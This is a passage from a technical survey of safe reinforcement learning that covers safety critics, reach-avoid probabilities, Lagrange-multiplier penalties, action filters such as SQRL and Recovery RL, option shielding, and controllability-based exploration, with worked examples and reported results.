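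Chen and colleagues separate the two with a method modelled on TD(λ). For each update, the program draws a random number of steps n, which averages 100 when λ is 0.99, and finds the worst margin over those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the critic's estimate for the final state. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and the values approach the undiscounted ones as λ approaches 1. This gave more accurate margins and safe-set boundaries than one-step learning on simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions. The method needs recordings long enough to contain the danger, because a short draw that leaves out the final estimate misses anything that happens later.

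Other researchers have questioned the discounted equation. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Fisac's discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that leaves the boundary of the reachable set unchanged, and its numerical results closely match Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

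### Why removing the discount is no easy cure

Setting γ = 1 makes the failure equation exact, but the equation may have more than one solution. Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between two safe states, A and B. The undiscounted equations are F(A) = F(B) and F(B) = F(A). The true probability of failure is 0, but setting both values to 0.3 or both to 1 also satisfies the equations. If both estimates start at 0.7, every TD error is 0 and the estimates never change. With any γ below 1, the only solution is 0.

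Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study what these extra solutions look like. They assume that each action has a fixed result and that the agent has a finite number of actions. Their critic labels an action 0 if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking it, and 1 if it can't:

b(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise min b(s′, a′)

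The equation takes the minimum over the actions available in the next state because one safe action there is enough. If every action in every state has the label 1, each minimum is also 1 and the equation holds. This solution is useless because it marks every state as unsafe.

Castellano and colleagues prove that all other solutions are safe to use. In each one, the states with at least one action labelled 0 form a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, as long as it avoids actions labelled 1. The agent can't enter this region from outside. Suppose there are two safe circular tracks with no route between them. The equation has four solutions: both tracks are safe, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The second and third solutions each reject a track that the agent could have used, but no solution labels a state safe if failure is unavoidable there.

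To keep the critic from calling everything unsafe, Castellano and colleagues give it data known to be safe. This could be a set of states and actions near a stable position, or recordings of a policy that the designer trusts. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The network learns to label the known safe data 0.
2. The agent runs episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently considers safe.
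3. The program uses the equation to label the recorded transitions and adds those with a label of at least 0.5 to a set of unsafe examples.
4. The network trains until it classifies both sets correctly.
5. The program recomputes the unsafe labels, since the network has changed, and repeats the training until the labels and the network agree.

The safe examples keep their label of 0 throughout. Castellano and colleagues found that this helped prevent collapse into the all-unsafe solution, but they have no proof that it always will. Their theorem is also limited to exact solutions over the whole state space, while the program checks only the transitions it has recorded.

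They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to avoid falling past the horizontal, and compared it with Fisac's critic at γ = 0.9999. The binary critic led to far fewer failures over 10,000 training episodes, and after training, nearly all of its episodes were safe. Fisac's critic did as well only when they required a large positive margin, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from. The binary critic may have led to fewer failures during training partly because it learned from known safe data before its first episode.

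The binary label works less well when disturbances are random. If a gust of wind could knock a drone out of the air from any position, no position counts as safe, even if such a gust comes only once in a million flights. A designer then needs the probability of failure from each position.

### The probability of arriving safely

Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, learn the probability that an agent reaches a target set without entering a failure state first. Unlike the failure probabilities above, a high value is good. The TD target has three cases and no discount:

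0 if the state is a failure state

1 if the state is in the target set

V(s′) otherwise

The target set makes the probability informative over long periods. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of failure per step, the probability of eventual failure is 1 everywhere, so it can't help the agent choose between states. With a target ten steps away, the probability of arriving safely is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and with a target 100 steps away it is about 37%.

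It also gives the equation a second fixed value to start from. Failures push the estimates down and arrivals push them up, so the network has examples of both. The solution is unique if the agent is certain to eventually reach the target or a failure state. A robot that can go back and forth between A and B forever violates this condition, and the values of A and B could again be anything.

Earlier reach-avoid methods kept the discount. Hsu and colleagues prove that their method can only underestimate the set of states from which the agent can succeed. The error is cautious because an imaginary episode that ends before the agent arrives counts as a failure. With γ = 0.9, the ten-step trip above would have a value of about 0.32 instead of 0.90. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also discounts safe arrivals and shows that, for a fixed policy, the discounted and undiscounted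 values are above zero in the same states, though the discounted value is still too low to use as a probability.

Fontanari and colleagues train their network on transitions from a given policy. They start the agent in random states, run the policy, and store each pair of consecutive states. They then train on these pairs with experience replay and a target network. The method needs a simulator that can produce transitions, but not the simulator's equations or the probability of each disturbance. This matters for legged robots because their equations change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

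#### Tests against a worst-case method

The main comparison is with Lipschitz Continuous Reachability Learning (LCRL), a 2025 method that rates a state safe only if the agent succeeds under every disturbance within a fixed limit. In a one-dimensional example, the largest disturbance is four times as strong as the agent's largest control input, so an opponent who always applied it could keep the agent from ever reaching the target. LCRL is therefore so cautious that it rejects every state outside the target. But the disturbance is random and its limit is four standard deviations from the average, so the probabilistic method finds many states from which the agent is very likely to succeed.

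To test the methods on harder tasks, Fontanari and colleagues selected 1,000 states per system and ran the policy 4,000 times from each one. They counted a state as successful if they could be 99.5% confident that its success probability was at least 0.99, and unsuccessful if they could be equally confident that it was lower. They chose 0.99 because no finite number of runs can establish a probability of exactly 1. For success probabilities near 0.99, 4,000 runs give an error margin of about 0.4 percentage points. Less than 4.5% of states met neither criterion.

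In the drone-racing task, a drone has to overtake another safely and reach a gate first. The other drone's acceleration is uncertain by up to 2 metres per second squared. LCRL and the probabilistic method both evaluate the policy LCRL learned. Over three training runs, the probabilistic method consistently had fewer missed alarms, meaning unsuccessful states that it rated successful. It also had somewhat fewer false alarms. LCRL could match its missed alarms only with a stricter threshold, which raised LCRL's false alarms above 6%.

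The other task uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must reach the 50-metre mark without falling while random disturbances change its speed. LCRL had difficulty learning a policy for this robot, so both methods evaluated a policy trained with a standard algorithm. LCRL's median rate of missed alarms was about 4% higher than the probabilistic method's, although their best runs were very close. The probabilistic method had almost no false alarms.

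The false alarms arise partly because the methods address different questions. If a state succeeds 99.5% of the time but fails under the worst disturbance, rejecting it is correct by LCRL's standard, but the test counts the rejection as a false alarm. The missed alarms are stronger evidence against LCRL. A state that succeeds under every permitted disturbance has a success probability of 1, so an exact worst-case method would have no missed alarms. LCRL probably had some because its learned opponent didn't find the worst disturbances, as Fontanari and colleagues suspect happened with Hopper.

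The probabilistic method took much longer to run:

| Average computing time | Drone racing | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| LCRL | 53 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Probabilistic method, collecting data | 11 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Probabilistic method, training | 2.6 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Probabilistic method, total | 2.8 hours | 8.5 hours |

LCRL was especially fast on Hopper because it did not have to learn a policy there. Giving it more time did not improve its results. Fontanari and colleagues think their method might work with less data but have not tested this.

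#### What happens without a target

Fontanari and colleagues also trained a version on Hopper with only two cases, 0 in a failure state and V(s′) otherwise. A run now counted as a success if the robot stayed upright for 500 steps. Of the states they tested, 74.6% were truly unsuccessful and 23.6% truly successful, but the network classified them all as unsafe.

This is the same all-unsafe answer that Castellano and colleagues warn about. The only fixed value in the training data was 0, and nothing pushed the estimates up. But the answer may be right in one sense. If the disturbances would eventually knock the robot over, its probability of never falling really is 0, which is not what the 500-step test measures. Either way, the critic can't help choose between states. The experiment is equivalent to using SQRL's critic without its discount, so it doesn't show how SQRL performs with the discount.

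#### Using the probability as a shield

Fontanari and colleagues used the learned probability to decide when a safer backup policy should take over from the main one. The main policy was fast but had been trained without disturbances. The backup policy had been trained with them and with less weight on speed. The network estimated the backup policy's probability of success. At each step, the program simulated 100 possible next states and averaged the network's estimates for them. If the average was below 0.99, the backup policy took control.

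The robot had to move forward 6 metres without falling. Each test consisted of 100 attempts with the shield and 100 without, under the same disturbances, and was repeated with 11 random seeds. The table shows the average number of successes and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Maximum disturbance (metres per second) | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1 ± 1.6 | 97.1 ± 5.2 |
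| 0.15 (the training level) | 97.2 ± 4.2 | 90.8 ± 7.7 |
| 0.20 | 91.0 ± 8.3 | 83.1 ± 10.0 |

With disturbances at the training level, the shield reduced average failures from 9.2 to 2.8 per 100 attempts. It still helped when the disturbances were stronger than any in the training data, but the robot fell in 9% of those attempts.

Even at the training level, 97.2% falls short of the 99% that the threshold was meant to ensure. Fontanari and colleagues blame the training data, which came from states that the backup policy visits, while the fast policy takes the robot into different ones. Another possible reason is that the threshold allows a 1% risk each time it applies. If the main policy regains control whenever the estimate recovers, the robot can take that risk several times in one run. The shield also needs a simulator running alongside the robot to produce the possible next states, and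 all of these tests took place in simulation.

### Learning the policy and its danger together

Fontanari's method assumes that a policy already exists. A low value means that this policy is likely to fail from that state, so the method can reject a state that a better policy could handle. It cannot find that better policy, but Fontanari and colleagues plan to extend the method to learn the policy as well.

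Learning both at once is difficult because each change in the policy changes the probability of failure. Rao and colleagues take on this problem with the safety margin. They learn a safety value S for the agent's current policy, and use it to cap the value of reward. Leaving out disturbances, their target is:

(1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + max Q(s′, a′), S(s, a) }

If an action has an expected return of 50 points but a safety value of 3, the second minimum is 3. The agent can raise this minimum only by becoming safer, not by earning more reward. This works only if margins and returns are on similar scales, so the designer has to choose how many points a metre of distance is worth. That choice resembles setting a penalty, but it is less critical because rescaling the margin doesn't change which states have negative margins.

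The agent chooses actions using Q, S measures how safe those choices are, and S in turn limits Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the best action and make S jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update S with larger steps than Q, so that S can adjust before the policy changes much. They prove that learning converges when the values are stored in a table. With neural networks, their agents had almost no safety violations on simulated control tasks, but that count comes from tests after training, when the agents had already learned where the danger was.

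## Turning predicted danger into a choice of action

Most methods, unlike Rao and colleagues', keep the reward value and the danger estimate separate until the agent has to choose an action. There are three common ways to combine them. A weighted penalty subtracts a multiple of the danger from the reward value. An action filter blocks any action whose predicted danger exceeds a threshold. The third way is to switch to a backup policy whenever the main policy would take an action that is too dangerous.

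Suppose the agent can choose between a risky action worth 10, with a failure probability of 0.2, and a careful one worth 8, with a failure probability of 0.02. With a penalty weight w, it compares 10 − 0.2w with 8 − 0.02w, so it prefers the careful action only if w is above 2/0.18, or about 11.1, and still chooses the risky one at a weight of 11. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 removes the risky action and leaves the careful one. If the main policy proposes the risky action, a switch with the same threshold activates the backup policy, which might stop the robot for a reward of 0.

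Changing the scale of the rewards changes the right penalty weight but not the filter's threshold. If the risky action were worth 100, the penalty would need a weight above 511, but the filter would work as before. However, the filter ignores how much reward is at stake. At a threshold of 0.05, it allows a failure probability of 0.049 for a gain of 1 point and blocks one of 0.051 for a gain of 1,000. At a threshold of 0.01, it would block both actions in the example, and the designer would have to decide what the agent does when every action is blocked.

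### Adjusting the weight to meet a risk limit

A designer who sets a penalty for failure doesn't know how often the resulting policy will fail. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) raise this objection in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. They add that a chemical plant's yield and the harm from an explosion should hardly be measured on the same scale, especially if people could die. In their method, the designer sets an acceptable probability of failure, and the program searches for the weight to give reward relative to risk.

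The agent learns the reward value Q and the failure probability F with updates like those of Q-learning, then picks the action with the highest value of:

ξ Q(s, a) − F(s, a)

Here ξ (xi) is the weight on reward, so a smaller ξ means more caution. In the example, the agent switches from the careful action to the risky one when ξ rises above about 0.09 (1/11.1).

Training starts with ξ = 0, so the agent first learns the policy with the lowest risk it can find. If even that policy exceeds the limit, the designer knows early on that the limit is probably out of reach. Otherwise, the program raises ξ in small steps, has the agent relearn after each one, and stops when the risk exceeds the limit. The search approaches the limit from below, but the agent still has to fail during training to learn F.

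In a grid world with failure states along two edges, the agent moved in a wrong direction 21% of the time, and the limit on risk was 0.13. The policy with the highest reward value exceeded the limit in two squares. The search ended at ξ = 0.64 with a policy that stayed within it in every square.

The main experiment used a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow close to an ideal rate for 16 time steps while random inflows changed the tank's level. A run failed if the level left its permitted range. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their method with a 2002 planning method by Pu Li and colleagues, which fixes the schedule of outflows in advance. They trained one controller that also followed a fixed schedule and another that could react to the current level. The table shows the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

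| Controller | Failure limit 20% | Failure limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li's planned schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The controller that reacted to the level did best, but it had information that the planned schedule didn't use. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one was better at the 20% limit and worse at the 10% limit. Learning helps here mostly because it still works when the inflows follow an unusual distribution or the equations are nonlinear. In a harder version, the controller also had to keep two chemical concentrations within range, and the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%. A designer who wanted 5% would have found at ξ = 0 that the controller did not get that low.

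Geibel and Wysotzki also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's κ rule on the tank. At every value of κ, the agent learned to hold the outflow at the ideal rate and ignore the level. This policy always earns the best possible reward, so it produces none of the worse-than-expected results that the rule weights more heavily, however often the level leaves its range.

Geibel and Wysotzki's method gives no guarantee in advance. For a fixed ξ, learning with tables converges only if reward and risk have the same discount factor, among other conditions. If the factors differ, the policy may oscillate. The designer can still measure the finished policy's risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki did with 1,000 test runs per policy.

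### The Lagrange multiplier as a moving penalty

Most later methods adjust a weight on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda, unrelated to the λ in TD(λ)). The designer sets a budget d for the expected cost C. After each round of training, the program changes the multiplier by:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (C − d) )

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. λ rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

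In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) combine this update with TD learning. Their critic learns the value of a single penalised reward, r − λc, where c is the cost of the current step. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the critic has time to adjust to changes in the policy and λ, and the policy has time to adjust to changes in λ. The program updates λ using costs measured over whole episodes, so errors in the critic's estimates don't directly distort the comparison with the budget. Tessler and colleagues prove that learning converges to a policy within the budget if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is a policy that meets the budget.

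The method was tested on six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%, to make the motors last longer. No fixed penalty weight suited all six. A weight of 0.1 brought Hopper down to 15.7% but left Humanoid at 28.5%, and it lowered HalfCheetah's reward from 2,989.5 to -0.4. The moving multiplier met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the others. It did badly on Walker2d, where the agent earned a reward of 591.6 and ended slightly over the limit, while an agent with no penalty earned 3,364.1 and met the limit at 24.6%.

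#### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the failure probability of the agent from the first example must be at most 0.1. While λ is below 11.1, the agent takes the risky action, fails 20% of the time, and λ rises. Once λ is above 11.1, the agent takes the careful action, fails 2% of the time, and λ falls. With η = 10, λ rises by 1 per update and falls by 0.8, so in the long run the agent takes the risky action in 44% of updates. Its average failure rate is exactly 0.1, but for nearly half of training it fails at twice the permitted rate.

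A policy that chose the risky action at random 44% of the time would meet the budget without oscillating. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a proof that the best policy under one limit may need a random choice of this kind in a single state. They still use only deterministic policies, partly because these are more predictable.

Delay makes the swings larger. If the policy takes 20 updates to respond to a change in λ, λ climbs to about 31 before the agent becomes careful, then takes 25 updates to fall back to 11.1. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The usual update acts like an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors, so it tends to overshoot. The paper adds one term that responds to the present excess cost and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, and reports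 better results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

The evidence for this correction is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the corrected multiplier and an ordinary one, even after a lot of tuning. It gives these costs per episode for a simulated car during training:

| Method | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52.00 | 68.02 |
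| Ordinary multiplier | 16.65 | 51.00 | 64.07 |
| Corrected multiplier | 13.72 | 48.00 | 83.00 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The corrected multiplier lowered the average cost by about a third, but the costliest 1% of episodes were worse than with no constraint. *Saute RL*'s own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, had a cost of zero in at least 99% of episodes. Its task reward was slightly lower, at 2.81 compared with 2.96 without a constraint.

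Researchers were still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, but reports tests only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state, so that the agent can act more cautiously near danger than elsewhere. It explains that representing these multipliers with a neural network makes the oscillation worse, and adds a term that reacts immediately to violations.

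### Correcting a single action

An agent learns from a penalty only after it fails, as in the corridor that ends in a pit. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) avoid this delay in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* by using a filter that changes a dangerous action by the smallest amount that makes it acceptable.

Suppose a data centre is at 78 degrees with a limit of 80, and a model predicts that each unit of the agent's action adds 4 degrees. If the agent proposes an action of 1, the predicted temperature is 82, so the filter reduces the action to 0.5. For several motors at once, the correction is:

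a = a₀ − g × max( 0, (c + g·a₀ − C) / (g·g) )

Here a₀ is the proposed action, c is the current reading, C is its limit, and g lists how strongly each part of the action affects the reading. A neural network predicts g from the state. The formula assumes that the agent is close to only one limit at a time.

Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end in violations. Their agents then learned simulated tasks without any violations. The filter uses no TD learning because it predicts only one step ahead. This is enough for systems that respond quickly, if the designer leaves some margin for momentum. A car that needs 50 metres to stop requires an estimate of what happens beyond the next step.

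### SQRL: a filter with a long-term critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic as the filter. The critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them, so the paper's algorithm, SQRL, starts with pre-training where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. For example, a four-legged robot first learns to walk at 0.3 metres per second and later has to run at 0.4.

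During pre-training, the agent learns the easier task with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. The program periodically records a few new episodes with the filter on and trains the critic on them.

At each step, the program draws several candidate actions from the policy, and the filter masks out actions if the critic's estimate of their danger is above the threshold. The agent takes one of the remaining actions, and is more likely to choose those with higher probability under the policy. During pre-training, it instead picks candidates with estimates just below the threshold, because they show most clearly where safe behaviour ends.

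If every candidate is above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted danger. In the experiments, these actions usually steadied the robot and left it little chance to earn more reward in that episode.

When the agent moves on to the harder task, the filter blocks dangerous actions from the first step. A Lagrange multiplier also penalises the policy for proposing them, which makes the policy less likely to propose them again.

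#### Whose failures the critic predicts

A replay buffer mixes data from many policies, which can make a safety critic too pessimistic. Suppose an early, nearly random policy fell on 30% of its crossings of a ledge, while the current policy falls on 2%. A critic trained on equal amounts of data from each would estimate a 16% chance of falling. With a threshold of 10%, the filter would block the crossing, even though the current policy's 2% risk is below the threshold. The agent would then stop recording new crossings, so nothing would correct the estimate.

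Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent episodes from the filtered policy, so it should estimate how dangerous an action is if the filter stays on afterwards. This is circular, because the filter depends on the critic, which learns from the filtered episodes. Early in training the critic rates almost everything as dangerous, so a filter based on it would reject most safe actions. In practice, they collect the data with the filter on but compute the TD targets using next actions from the unfiltered policy. The critic's estimates are therefore closer to the danger for the unfiltered agent, and probably somewhat too high for the filtered one.

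#### Results on three simulated tasks

All failure rates below are from learning the harder task and leave out failures during pre-training.

In the navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of episodes. With the threshold at 0.05 the agent went round the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed between them.

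The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster. It fell about three times as often when trained with the same algorithm without the critic. With the critic, it also learned more steadily, since early falls no longer cut its episodes short.

In the third task, a five-fingered robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but soft actor-critic without a filter rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can be too cautious on this task.

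### What SQRL's safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that every policy the agent uses on the new task has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. They say that they do not make these assumptions in the experiments.

The critic must be exact for every state and action in the agent's experience. If an action has a true danger of 0.2 and the critic estimates 0.04, a filter with a threshold of 0.05 accepts it. Because the program draws several candidate actions at every step, it has several chances to draw one whose danger the critic underestimates. The critic in the experiments also evaluates the unfiltered policy, while the theorem concerns the filtered one.

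For the proof to hold, the pre-training data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later. This is hard to reconcile with the method's purpose of learning new tasks. A robot that has only walked at 0.3 metres per second has seen few of the leg positions and speeds it will reach at 0.4. In one test, Srinivasan and colleagues also increased the friction under the robot's feet by 25%, so even familiar actions had new consequences. The robot's safety in these tests is evidence that the critic can generalise, but the proof doesn't cover that generalisation.

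The proof assumes that from every non-failure state, some action has a chance of leading to another non-failure state. An action that ends in a fall 99% of the time would satisfy this assumption, but the filter would still reject it. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, that every non-failure state has an action the filter accepts. A robot that has already lost its balance may have no such action, and then there is no limit on how dangerous the fallback action can be.

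The remaining assumption is that any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above the threshold. With SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, this rules out tasks where an action has a 1% chance of causing an immediate fall. If the assumption holds and the critic is exact, the filter should block every action that could cause a failure, so the agent never fails. The theorem therefore applies to tasks where a perfect filter could remove all danger, and gives no useful guarantee against small risks that add up.

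SQRL's default discount factor for danger is 0.7. In the earlier example of an agent with a 1% chance of failing at every step, this lowers the critic's estimate to about 0.02, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would accept every step. Yet over an episode of 500 steps, the length used for the four-legged robot, the agent would have a more than 99% chance of failing.

The proof also omits one discount factor. An action with a 12% chance of immediate failure and no danger afterwards has a value of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084. It satisfies the assumption because 12% is above the 10% threshold, but the filter accepts it because 0.084 is below 0.1. The assumption should require an immediate risk above the threshold divided by the discount factor, which here is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%.

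### Switching to a recovery policy

SQRL can choose only among actions that its task policy proposes, and that policy may have learned little about escaping danger. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy for this purpose. The task policy learns only from reward, while the recovery policy learns to minimise the danger estimated by the safety critic. If the task policy proposes an action whose estimated danger exceeds the threshold, the agent carries out an action from the recovery policy instead.

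The critic predicts failures for the two policies combined, since this is how the agent behaves. Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of failure. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected these examples by placing the agent in various positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to show how to complete the task.

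The program must also choose which action to store. Suppose the task policy proposes the risky action from the first example, and the recovery policy instead stops the robot, for a reward of 0. If the program stores the stop, the task policy never learns that its own proposal led to that reward, and may keep proposing the risky action forever. The program therefore stores the proposed action with the result of the recovery action. The task policy then learns that proposing the risky action earns 0, and switches to the careful one, worth 8. Shani and colleagues' surrogate approach relabels exploratory actions in the same way. Without relabelling, the agent in one test rarely completed its task.

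Thananjeyan and colleagues tested each method ten times in each of six simulated environments. They added 1 to each method's counts of successes and constraint violations, then divided the first by the second to get its score. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The other methods included SQRL, Lagrange multipliers and fixed penalties. Nearly all those that handled constraints used the same critic and recorded failures as Recovery RL, so the difference came mainly from how the agent used the critic's estimates.

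The score can rank an agent higher even though it has many more violations. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, while one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9. But the separate counts also favour Recovery RL, which generally had fewer violations and a similar number of successes. These counts exclude the deliberate collisions in the recorded data.

Recovery RL was also tested on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it comes from three runs per method, and the only other methods tested on the robot were a Lagrange multiplier and an agent with no constraints.

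In two tasks where a robot had to pull out one block without toppling the others, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that simply followed the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy couldn't handle. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor at that point, which would help only if the person had enough time to react.

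Performance in the block task also fell sharply without pre-training on recorded failures, while switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy did much less harm. About 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for pre-training, although the main experiments used 20,000.

### Shielding whole courses of action

A filter that checks one action at a time may not reject a move until the agent has already committed to a dangerous route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the danger estimate to options, courses of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next intersection.

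Their method starts from rules that a person has written. One rule makes a move unsafe if the next square contains a pedestrian. From these rules and the sensor readings, a logic program calculates p(s, a), the probability that a single action is safe. A safety critic then learns P(s, o), the probability that the whole option o will be safe from state s. Its TD target is:

p(s, a) × [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(s′, o) ]

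β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in the next state. If it ends there, only the present action counts. Otherwise the target multiplies the safety of this action by the estimated safety of the rest. For an option with three steps that are safe with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the critic learns 0.8 for the last step, 0.72 for the last two and 0.72 for the whole option. A shield that looks one step ahead would give the option's first step a safety of 1.

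This equation needs no discount. Ascari and colleagues prove that it has a unique solution if every option must end within some fixed number of steps. An option's own rules determine how the agent moves while the option runs, so its safety doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it. The critic can therefore learn from data collected under any policy for choosing options, which avoids SQRL's problem with old data. But P(s, o) measures safety only until the option ends. Even if every option at the next intersection is dangerous, the option that leads there can still have a safety of 1.

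The method multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the two actions in the first example were options and the policy chose each half the time. The risky one would have a safety of 0.8 and the careful one 0.98, so the agent would choose them 45% and 55% of the time. Its overall chance of failure would fall only from 11% to about 10%. Reweighting has a much larger effect when an option is almost certain to be unsafe, and it completely removes any option with a safety of 0.

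Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had four options, each taking it to the next intersection in one direction. In half of the episodes, pedestrians made the shortest route to the goal unsafe. The larger map also had a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could fail to stop in time. Each method ran for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

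The table shows how much the method reduced violations compared with other methods that learned to reach the goal. One version trained the critic beforehand, and the other trained it along with the policy.

| Map and comparison | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large map, options with no safety method | Near zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large map, Lagrange multiplier | Near zero violations | 83% fewer |
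| Small map, Lagrange multiplier | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small map, fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small map, one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The figures for training alongside the policy are a better guide to what to expect when the agent has no safe place to practise, because the near-zero counts appear to leave out any violations that occurred during data collection for pre-training.

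A useful penalty was hard to find in tuning runs on the large map. Ascari and colleagues tried six fixed penalties from 0.1 to 1, and none produced an agent that reached the goal. When they used Lagrange multipliers, some settings that made the multipliers change quickly kept violations between 206 and 270, but those agents never reached the goal either. The agent trained with the setting they chose for the main comparison did reach it, with 773 violations.

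The rules and sensors in these tests were always correct, and a person had designed the options. A real car would have uncertain sensors and might meet dangers that no rule covers. Ascari and colleagues criticise SQRL for assuming that every failure ends the episode, since a car can usually continue after a minor bump. But their own episodes also ended at the first violation, and they didn't include SQRL in the comparison.

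## Using the size of the TD error to guide exploration

An action filter removes dangerous actions, but the agent still has to decide which of the remaining ones to try. Epsilon-greedy exploration leaves part of that decision to chance. Directed exploration instead gives each action a bonus B and picks the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) + ω B(s, a)

The weight ω sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus usually rewards uncertainty. For example, it may grow with the time since the agent last tried the action, or with the standard deviation of the action's estimated value.

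This can lead the agent into danger. If the bonus is the standard deviation and ω is 0.5, the +10/-50 gamble scores 4 + 0.5 × 18 = 13, so the agent prefers it to a sure payment of 12. A bonus for rarely tried actions is also dangerous near a pit, because stepping in is what a careful agent has tried least. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013) adds that repeated visits to a very random area are wasteful, since more data won't improve the estimates there.

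### Preferring actions with small errors

Gehring and Precup give the agent a bonus for predictability. They define the controllability of an action as minus its average absolute TD error:

C(s, a) = −E[ |δ| ]

The agent learns it alongside the values, using the TD error it has already computed:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′ [ |δ| + C(s, a) ]

This adds very little computation per step and suits function approximation. The step size α′ is smaller than the one for the values, so the values settle first and fewer of the recorded errors come from bad estimates. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q + ωC.

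If the gamble's estimate is correct at 4, a win produces an absolute error of 6 and a loss an absolute error of 54, so the average absolute error is 10.8. With ω = 0.5, the gamble's score is 4 - 0.5 × 10.8 = -1.4, and the agent refuses it. Unlike asymmetric weighting of TD errors, this method does not change Q, so a designer can lower ω later and still have the ordinary values.

The simplest test was an 18-by-18 grid with a fixed goal and several slippery patches. An ordinary step gives a reward of -1, and a step out of a patch square gives a random reward drawn uniformly between -12 and 10. These random rewards also average -1, so an agent maximizing expected return has no reason to walk around a patch. But with correct values, the TD error on leaving a patch square ranges from -11 to 11 and averages 5.5 in absolute value. The error on an ordinary step is 0, apart from the effects of exploration.

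Gehring and Precup ran 10,000 trials of 2,400 episodes. The agent that used controllability learned faster than plain Sarsa, and its returns varied less. Intermediate values of ω gave the most stable value estimates.

The bonus is weaker at the edge of a patch than these figures suggest. The random reward comes on leaving a patch square, so the step into the patch has no error of its own once the values are correct. The agent gets a warning there only because the estimates inside the patch keep fluctuating, by roughly 1 point at a step size of 0.1. Gehring and Precup's next experiment used a version of the update that carries low controllability back to earlier actions, as TD learning does with reward:

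C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′ [ |δ| + C(s, a) − γ₂ C(s′, a′) ]
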